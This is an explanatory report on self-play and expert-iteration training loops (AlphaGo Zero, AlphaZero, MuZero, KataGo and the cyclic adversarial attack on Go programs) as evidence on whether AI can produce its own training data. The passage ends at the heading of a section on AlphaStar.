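# Self-play and expert iteration as evidence that AI models can generate their successors' training data

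## How a model can train on data it generates

In a self-generated data loop, a model repeatedly produces data, a procedure selects or scores it, and the model or its successor trains on the result. The data may be moves in a board game, written solutions to mathematics problems, or computer programs. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, made the idea famous in 2017. Within a few years, researchers applied it to language models through methods such as STaR, which retrains a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer.

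Training on self-generated data matters to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software, and so themselves, with little added hardware. Each new model would still need training data, which people may not be able to supply. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that humans may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", above which AI must construct better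 data than anyone could extract from human experts, for instance by thinking for a long time about each demonstration. It expects this ceiling to slow an explosion but not stop it. Models already learn from their own checked attempts in mathematics and coding, and Chan and colleagues treat how widely that approach generalises as the key question about data.

### The parts of the loop

In most versions, a model generates data, the data is judged, the model trains on the results, and the cycle repeats. A language-model loop starts from a base model, a network already trained on a large body of mostly human text, while some game-playing loops start from a network with random weights.

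The model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible moves in a position or the possible answers to a question. It generates data by sampling from those probabilities, so the same question asked eight times can produce eight different answers. A verifier then gives each sample a numerical score, called the reward, which is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier may be the rules of a game, an answer key, a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should), a proof checker or another model.

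There are two common ways to train on graded answers. Rejection sampling discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the remaining answers. Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a version that weights each answer by its reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. Training makes answers above the baseline more probable and answers below it less probable. If every attempt earns the same reward, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

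A model can get outside help and still count as training on "self-generated" data. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human annotation, even if it uses outside verifiers or teacher models. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, are stricter about teachers. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure, and they include in it any loop in which a stronger model sets and grades a weaker model's work. The stricter definition is the relevant one for the forecast, because the best existing model has no better model to copy.

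### Where new information enters

It is fair to ask how a model could learn anything from itself that it does not already know. If it trains on its own unfiltered output, it can't. Li and colleagues make the point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: no processing of data can add information about the source from which the data came. Let X stand for the task, Zₜ for the model after t rounds, and I(X; Zₜ) for the information that the model holds about the task. With no outside signal,

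I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

The best possible outcome is that nothing gets lost. In practice finite samples and imperfect training lose something every round, and the model deteriorates. If an outside signal S takes part in the loop, the bound loosens to

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ),

where the added term is whatever the signal carries about the task that the model does not already hold. This is only an upper limit. It leaves room for improvement and does not guarantee any. It also explains the division of labour in the loop: random sampling supplies variety but no information about which answers are right, and the signal picks among the samples.

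A verifier is the clearest example of such a signal. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits degraded severely without a filter, but when a verifier removed poor samples, they became sharp and ended up looking comparable to the output of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. In the paper's theoretical analysis of linear regression, the model converges over many rounds to the verifier's estimate of the truth, so the early gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

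An environment, such as a simulator or a machine that runs code, can give a model feedback that includes the consequences of an action as well as a score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that wherever a good enough simulator exists, the supply of this feedback data grows directly with computing power.

Extra computation can teach a model something new even though, by the inequality above, it adds no information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the example of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's more general successor. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program that uses no human games, yet training produces megabytes of chess knowledge. They explain this by pointing out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation, for whom the rules already determine every good move. A learner with limited computation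 doesn't have those consequences until something works them out. Search does this by spending computation on many continuations or attempts before choosing one, so its results are new to the policy even though they were implicit in the rules.

Not all computation produces data a model can learn from, however. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a simple fixed rule. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, whose output is effectively noise to them. On rule 54 they kept improving as training went on. The three programs are nearly identical and take the same amount of computation to run. The data a loop generates must therefore contain structure that the current model can learn but has not yet learned.

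### Expert iteration

The standard recipe for turning search into training data is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. It has two players. The expert is a tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game before it settles on a move, and is slow. The apprentice is a neural network that proposes a move at once. One round goes as follows:

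1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a stock of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and arrives at a better-considered choice of move.
3. The apprentice trains to imitate those choices.
4. The improved apprentice guides the next search, and this stronger search replaces the old expert.

Step 3 is distillation, but the teacher is a slower procedure built around the student, so no stronger model is needed beforehand. The gap between expert and apprentice limits how much a round can improve the apprentice. If the search finds no better move than the network would have played anyway, imitating it does not improve the network. Step 4 reopens the gap, and without it the method would be a single round of imitation.

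Anthony, Tian and Barber tried this on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, their final agent, which combined the network with search, won 75.3%, 59.3% and 55.6% of its games against three settings of MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Its training had not yet converged. The evidence is modest because it comes from one game on a small board, and two of the three margins were fairly narrow. But it did establish that the mechanism works from self-play when wins and losses are judged perfectly. DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero along much the same lines.

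With language models, the slow procedure that serves as the "expert" is often just trying several times. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trained a model to shorten formal mathematical proofs, starting with 145,000 of them. In each round, the model wrote four candidate simplifications of every proof, and the compiler for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, rejected the invalid ones. The model then trained on the shortest valid version wherever it was at least 20% shorter than the original, and the next round began from the shortened proofs.

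### How far repeated sampling reaches

Some arithmetic shows what a loop of this kind can and can't get at. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of this over a set of problems is pass@k, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines it; pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Take 1,000 problems in three groups:

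| Problems | Success chance per attempt | Solved at least once in 8 attempts | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | about 398 | about 400 |
| 400 | 0.05 | about 135 | about 385 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 0.22 on average | about 533 | about 785 |

Pass@1 is 22%, pass@8 is 53% and pass@64 is 78.5%. Going from 8 attempts to 64 yields usable data on about 250 more problems, almost all of them in the group with a 5% success rate. However many attempts the model makes, it can produce usable data on at most 800 problems.

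Suppose a model solves each of 400 easy problems half the time and each of 400 harder ones 5% of the time. Eight attempts at every problem give about 1,600 correct solutions to the easy problems and 160 to the harder ones. If the model trains on every correct solution, ten-elevenths of the training examples come from problems it already solves half the time. Capping the number of solutions per problem corrects much of this imbalance. Repeating the loop has an advantage over drawing a single large batch of samples, because the model can improve between rounds. If training raises its success rate on the harder problems to 20%, eight attempts at each produce a correct solution to about 333 of them instead of 135, with no extra sampling.

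In real problem sets, the benefit of extra sampling depends on how difficulty is distributed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass@k, the expected share of problems solved within k attempts, is 1 − 1/(k + 1). That is 89% with 8 attempts and 98% with 64. Progress is slower when many problems have success chances near zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the unsolved share then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, so each further halving multiplies the number of attempts needed by a fixed factor. Problems with no chance of success remain unsolved regardless of the number of attempts.

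A chance of success of exactly zero is an idealisation, and an experimenter can't easily tell it from a small one. In the example, about 467 problems remain unsolved after 8 attempts, although only 200 are impossible. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting policy failed all 8 attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. It would presumably solve some of those with more attempts. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as hard only after 64 failures. On such problems every attempt typically earns a reward of zero, so the update vanishes, and direct reinforcement learning brought little or no improvement.

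*POPE* (2026) reports that a small model trained long enough on a set of hard problems, most of which it could not solve at the start, eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. A model can therefore start to earn reward on problems it could not solve before, but its failed attempts teach it very little. It has to get help elsewhere, for instance from skills it learns on other problems or from an easier version of the same problem. *Cog-DRIFT* trains the model on easier versions and finds that the gains carry over to the original problems.

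### Four questions for any loop

Loops that look alike on paper can be evidence for quite different things. Four questions bring out the differences.

- **Who or what sets the tasks?** A board game throws up new positions for free. A collection of mathematics problems is finite, and people usually wrote it. Some loops hand the job to a conjecturer, a model that writes problems for a solver to attempt, and then everything depends on whether those problems stay in the useful band between trivial and impossible.
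- **What judges the answers?** The rules of Hex are never wrong about who won. An answer key checks the final line of a solution and ignores the reasoning above it, and a model acting as judge can share the blind spots of the model it grades.
- **Where did improvement stop, and why?** Liu and colleagues observe that many self-play loops for language models reach a plateau, where further rounds bring little or no gain, after only a few rounds. A curve can also end because the researchers stopped paying for computation. The Hex run ended while the agent was still improving, so it gives no estimate of the method's ceiling.
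- **What transferred?** Transfer is improvement on tasks other than those the loop trained on. A network that has mastered Hex plays Hex and nothing else. A language model that practises on mathematics may get better at programming as well, or only at mathematics problems of the same type, and a forecast about general research ability depends heavily on which.

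## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's first Go programs, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, learned to predict the moves of human players and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and never trained on a human game. Its training is a form of expert iteration, with a neural network as the apprentice and a tree search as the expert.

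### One round of training

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo Zero's network takes the current position and the previous seven as input and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

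Before each move of a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined yet. The network evaluates that new position once, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path that led there. At each branching point, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

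Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, "total visits" counts the simulations that have tried any move from that position, and k is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network considers likely, and it shrinks as visits to a move accumulate. The search therefore begins with the network's suggestions and shifts towards whatever turns out well.

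Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves with probability proportional to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move. A little random noise in the starting probabilities lets the search also try moves that the network had rated as unlikely.

When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two labels: π, and a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

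(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

Suppose a position has three plausible moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The search finds that the first and third lead to bad positions, and it runs 200, 1,200 and 200 simulations on the three moves, so π is 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The second term of the loss is then about 2.43. If the network's probabilities matched π, this term would fall to 0.74, its minimum. If the network had also predicted v = −0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term would be (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44. Training reduces both terms, so the network will give the second move a much higher probability next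 time.

After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network and was used to generate training data, 25,000 games at a time.

### Search as the teacher, rules as the judge

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says that the program "becomes its own teacher". More exactly, the network's teacher is the search built around it. Running the network 1,600 times gives a better choice of move than running it once because the extra runs evaluate later positions. A network that misses a capture several moves ahead may recognise it once the stones are on the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) adds that the search averages over many evaluations, so the network's individual errors tend to cancel.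 The search also uses the rules of the game to determine exactly which position follows each move and to score any line of play that reaches the end of a game.

If v were badly wrong, however, the search would favour positions that the network overrates, and the network would then learn to favour them too. The result z keeps this error from reinforcing itself because it comes from finished games, scored by the rules. It is a crude label, since even a brilliant move in a lost game gets −1, but over millions of games good moves precede wins more often than bad ones do. The search thus provides detailed training targets for every position, and z ties them to real results.

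Self-play also keeps the tasks at a useful difficulty, because the opponent is always exactly as strong as the player.

Experiments showed that AlphaGo Zero's search kept producing better moves than its network, but no theorem guarantees this improvement. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* points out that AlphaZero's search can fail to improve on the network when it runs only a few simulations. A later variant, Gumbel MuZero, chooses which moves to examine in a way that provably improves the policy, a guarantee that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as unusual for this family of searches.

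### The two runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. The second network had twice as many residual blocks (repeated groups of layers) as the first.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

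The first run overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. At three hours, the program still played greedily for captures, as human beginners do. It went on to rediscover standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played variations that were new to professionals more often. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

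Self-play doesn't fully explain the 100–0 score, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained several designs on the same fixed set of games. Switching to residual blocks added over 600 rating points, and combining the move and value networks added about 600 more. These gains are large compared with the gap of roughly 1,450 points between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

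AlphaGo Master, the opponent in the second match, is a closer comparison. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games and used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11, which shows that a program trained without human data could beat one that started from it, though the result doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the features.

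### What the ratings mean

The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the difference between two players' ratings into a predicted result. If the ratings are R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of games, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Silver and colleagues rated their programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

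| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 Elo points over AlphaGo Master predicts a score of about 87%, close to the 89% it scored in their match, which used much longer time limits.

The last row is the most informative about training loops. It shows the network playing its most probable move without search. It was rated 2,130 points below the same network with search, which implies odds of about 210,000 to 1 against it winning. Nobody played enough games to check those odds. They are inferred from results against opponents of intermediate strength, so they are best read as meaning that the network without search would practically never win.

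After 29 million games of imitating the search, the network had learned only part of what the search could do. More training may have improved it considerably, or a single pass through a network of that size may be unable to reproduce the results of thousands of evaluations. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations. They also overstate the gap that mattered in training, since the tournament allowed five seconds per move and the training searches took about 0.4 seconds.

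The superhuman player was therefore the network combined with search. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which is still remarkable given that AlphaGo Fan used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

### Learning from people instead

To compare self-play with learning from human games, the researchers trained a second network with the same 20-block design to predict the human player's move and the winner in games from KGS, an online Go server. They then tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games.

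The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, picking the actual move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run and 51.3% for the one from the 40-day run. But the self-taught program became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

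The comparison is slightly biased toward self-play because the KGS games came from amateurs. Even so, it points to a drawback of training on human games, which, unlike the examples produced by the search, don't improve along with the network.

### AlphaZero

The method would be a narrow precedent if it worked only for Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* in December 2018, which applied nearly the same algorithm to all three games. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

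Most of the changes from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero removed features specific to Go. AlphaZero predicted an expected result instead of a chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. It no longer used the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, which had let AlphaGo Zero turn each training position into eight. It also dropped the 55% test, so the latest network always generated the data. Most settings stayed the same across the three games, and each search in training used 800 simulations.

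| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day run) |
| Result | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | won 91.2% | won 61% |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs built on decades of handcrafted chess and shogi knowledge. The figure for Go games comes from *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (Yamashita, 2019), which notes that the preliminary version of the AlphaZero paper listed only 21 million games and 34 hours of training.

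In its chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won about 26 games for each one it lost, but most games were draws. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 57%, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match doesn't show which is more efficient. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves, and independent training runs reached similar levels, so the evidence for its strength doesn't rest on that match alone.

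AlphaZero needed no human players to generate its training data, but generating the data took far more hardware than learning from it. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, called TPUs, to play the games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Although training lasted only nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go, playing the games took 45,000 chip-hours for chess and about 1.6 million for Go.

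### What carried over between games

AlphaZero shows that an algorithm can transfer from one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first demonstration that a game-playing program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero does not show that a trained network can transfer, because the researchers trained a separate network from random weights for each game. The Go network could not have taken a chess position as input. According to the 2017 version of the AlphaZero paper by Silver and colleagues, the Go network's input was 17 grids of numbers and its output covered 362 moves, while the chess network's input was 119 grids and its output covered 4,672 moves.

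Later work on chess also trained a new network for each set of rules, even though the changes were much smaller. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues studied nine variants of chess, including one that forbids castling and another that lets pawns move sideways. They used the same settings for every variant but trained each network from scratch. Their results show how easily the algorithm adapts, but they give little evidence about whether an existing network could have coped with the new rules, since the researchers did not test that.

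Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used AlphaZero-style training with networks that can handle boards of different sizes, and matched inputs and outputs that had the same meaning in two games. Each network trained on one game for 20 hours. Without further training, it then played another game against a network that had trained on the second game.

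Networks transferred to a different game usually won close to 0% of the time. Some transfers between closely related games were exceptions. A network trained on Minishogi, a small-board version of shogi, won 97% of its games of full shogi. Networks moved from a small board to a larger one also did well in many cases, partly because small-board games are quicker, so those networks had completed more rounds of training in the same 20 hours.

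After another 20 hours of training on the new game, earlier experience often helped in games where the aim is to form a line of pieces. But in several transfers from Diagonal Hex to ordinary Hex, it left the network much weaker than one that had trained only on Hex. Larger or more varied training runs might transfer better, but these small ones provide no evidence that mastering one board game gives a network a general ability to play others.

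Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, wrote that AI systems often fail on even slightly modified versions of tasks they have mastered, and presented their single algorithm as a step towards overcoming this. Applying it to a new game required no new theory or human examples, but it did require a full set of rules in code, and self-play had to generate all the data again.

### MuZero

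MuZero, the next system in the series, relaxed the requirement for rules. AlphaZero uses the rules throughout its search to determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and whether the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaced all three uses with a neural network that learns to predict what matters for planning: the good moves, the likely winner and any points scored along the way. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method had no rules to use.

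The same work directly tests search as a source of training targets. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, it replaces MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from rewards without searching ahead. With the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning version improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Networks that trained with more simulations per move also improved faster. This comparison covers only one game, but it is cleaner than AlphaGo Zero's match results because the rest of the system stayed the same.

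How much search improves play depends on the domain. Across the Atari games, the fully trained network played well with almost no search, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. In Go, longer searches improved play greatly throughout training.

MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it still played all its training games in the real environment, which supplied the legal moves in the current position, the effect of each move, and the score or winner. Without informative results, it had little to learn from. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must complete a long series of correct actions before scoring any points, MuZero scored 0 in the main evaluation, compared with about 4,750 for a human player.

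## Where self-play in games stopped improving or failed

By the end of their training runs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were improving very slowly. Improvement can slow because a program is close to perfect play, because its network is too small to learn more, or because some training setting is holding it back. Studies of smaller games help distinguish these explanations, because researchers can do hundreds of training runs and often know what perfect play is.

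### Strength, computation and network size

Hex suits this kind of study because larger boards make the game harder. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones set perfect play at a rating of 0 and gave weaker agents negative ratings.

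Each run began at random play, improved quickly for a while and then levelled off. Between random and perfect play, the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training computation was roughly

510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations and b is the width of the board. Ten times as much computation therefore bought about 500 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the cost of perfect play by seven. The best agents did reach perfect play, even on the 9×9 board, so here the game itself set the ceiling.

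Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured the effect of network size separately. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game about lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They converted each Elo rating R into a playing strength, γ = 10^(R/400), so that a player with twice an opponent's strength has an expected score of two-thirds. Two relations fitted the results for Connect Four, and those for Pentago were almost identical:

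- γ ∝ N^0.88, for a network with N parameters that has trained until it stops improving.
- γ ∝ C^0.55, for training computation C, if the network is the best size for that budget.

The first relation gives the maximum playing strength of a fixed network. Once the network has levelled off, more self-play barely improves it. Only a larger network raises the maximum, by about 350 Elo points for every tenfold increase in parameters. In Connect Four, this trend held until the agents came within 10 points of a perfect player. According to the second relation, a tenfold increase in computation adds about 220 points.

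Together, the relations determine the best network size for a given amount of computation. If N^0.88 is proportional to C^0.55, then N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. A network ten times larger is therefore worth using only with about 40 times as much computation. The way to reach a given strength with the least computation is to train a fairly large network and stop well before its strength levels off.

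If the same relation held for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network could have been up to 100 times too small for its training computation, which would help explain the slow progress late in the run. This extrapolation is speculative because Go is a much larger game and AlphaGo Zero used a different kind of network. The exponents vary even among small games. Jones's Hex results imply an exponent of about 1.3 for computation instead of 0.55, and Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference.

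Both studies find that ratings rise with the logarithm of computation. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, David Wu, who developed the Go program KataGo and posts as lightvector, describes this as the usual pattern across many games, whether the extra resources go into learning, search or a larger model. A program on such a curve that gains 220 points between day 1 and day 10 needs until day 100 to gain another 220, so its progress seems to stop even though it has not reached a fixed limit.

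A larger network can also play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, an African seed-capturing game, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games end with a nearly empty board, so the same few simple endings appear often in the training data. The largest Oware network kept getting better at judging these endings, while its judgement of openings improved at first and then deteriorated. Better judgement of endings doesn't make up for worse judgement of openings, because search alone can handle a simple ending. This explanation for the decline is tentative, since removing late positions from the training data is not enough to solve the problem.

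### What better methods bought KataGo

KataGo shows that much of an apparent limit can come from the training method. Like AlphaZero, it started from random play and used no human games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo used the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, compared with 74 years for ELF OpenGo.

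Wu then left out one group of techniques at a time in shorter runs and estimated how much each had accelerated training:

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and minor optimisations | 1.55 times |
| Mixing quick searches with thorough ones | 1.37 times |
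| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training targets | 1.25 times |

These multiply to a factor of about nine. The largest gain came from getting more feedback from each game. AlphaZero trains its position estimates on a single result per game, whereas a network that also predicts who will own each point gets a correction for the region it misjudged.

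A later run of 157 training days, which ended in June 2020, shows the effects of both network size and training settings. A network with 20 residual blocks gained only 16 Elo points in the 25 days before day 117, according to ratings published by KataGo's developers. A 40-block network trained on the same games gained 74 points in the last 21 of those days.

The larger network then stalled too, with a rating of 1,687 on day 117 and 1,690 on day 145. The developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network's weights, and the rating jumped to 1,919 by day 157. They were also experimenting with outside data during this period, but they attribute the jump to the learning rate. A training setting had therefore held the run back for a month in which self-play appeared to have reached its limit.

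Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020, and by November 2026 they had generated 106 million games. The newest network has the highest rating. Some of the recent progress has needed few new games. In March 2026, KataGo's training site released a strong network that a contributor had trained mostly on existing data with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are stronger and more efficient than KataGo's earlier designs, and the project began switching to them in August. However, KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

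### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness of this kind by training an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary was trained much like AlphaZero, except that it played every game against KataGo, learned only from its own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

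In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network misjudges these "cyclic" groups. For most of the game it typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and its confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

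The weakness is general enough for people to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. People have since beaten several other Go programs the same way, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

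From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tested two other defences. One was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and the adversary. The other was a new self-play program that used a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results.

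| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
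| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversaries received different amounts of training, so the rows are not a precise ranking of the defences.

Retraining increased the computation the attack needed and made it less reliable, but the networks did not learn the general principle. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when KataGo ran 4,096. To a human player, the new attacks are small variations on the old one and no harder to stop. The team also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which would needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against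 repetition prevented it from recapturing. The adversary that exploited this weakness won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

The transformer's failure suggests that KataGo's switch to transformers will not remove the problem by itself. More rounds of attack and defence might remove it, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so methods that find weaknesses with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations that game-playing agents handle badly without training an adversary.

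### Why self-play misses such positions

A self-play program trains on the positions that arise in its own games, so a rare kind of position has little influence on its network. Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero agents evaluate the most frequent positions most accurately, even though these are often the hardest to calculate. If dangerous rings of stones arose once in a million games, KataGo's 2019 run of 4.2 million games would have contained about four examples. Starting 0.08% of those games from such positions would have provided about 3,400.

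Rarity is only part of the explanation, because both sides in self-play also share the same errors. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, it has no reason to defend the ring when playing one side or to attack it when playing the other. The game then ends without exposing the mistake, and its result may reinforce it. Tseng and colleagues consider this lack of variety a likely cause of the cyclic weakness, since changing the type of network did not remove it. They did not test this explanation by training a Go program against varied opponents.

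Handicap games are a milder example. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* notes that ELF OpenGo and other AlphaZero-style programs play poorly when they start far behind, which seldom happens in games between equal players. KataGo plays these games better because it tries to improve its score as well as win.

### AlphaStar's league

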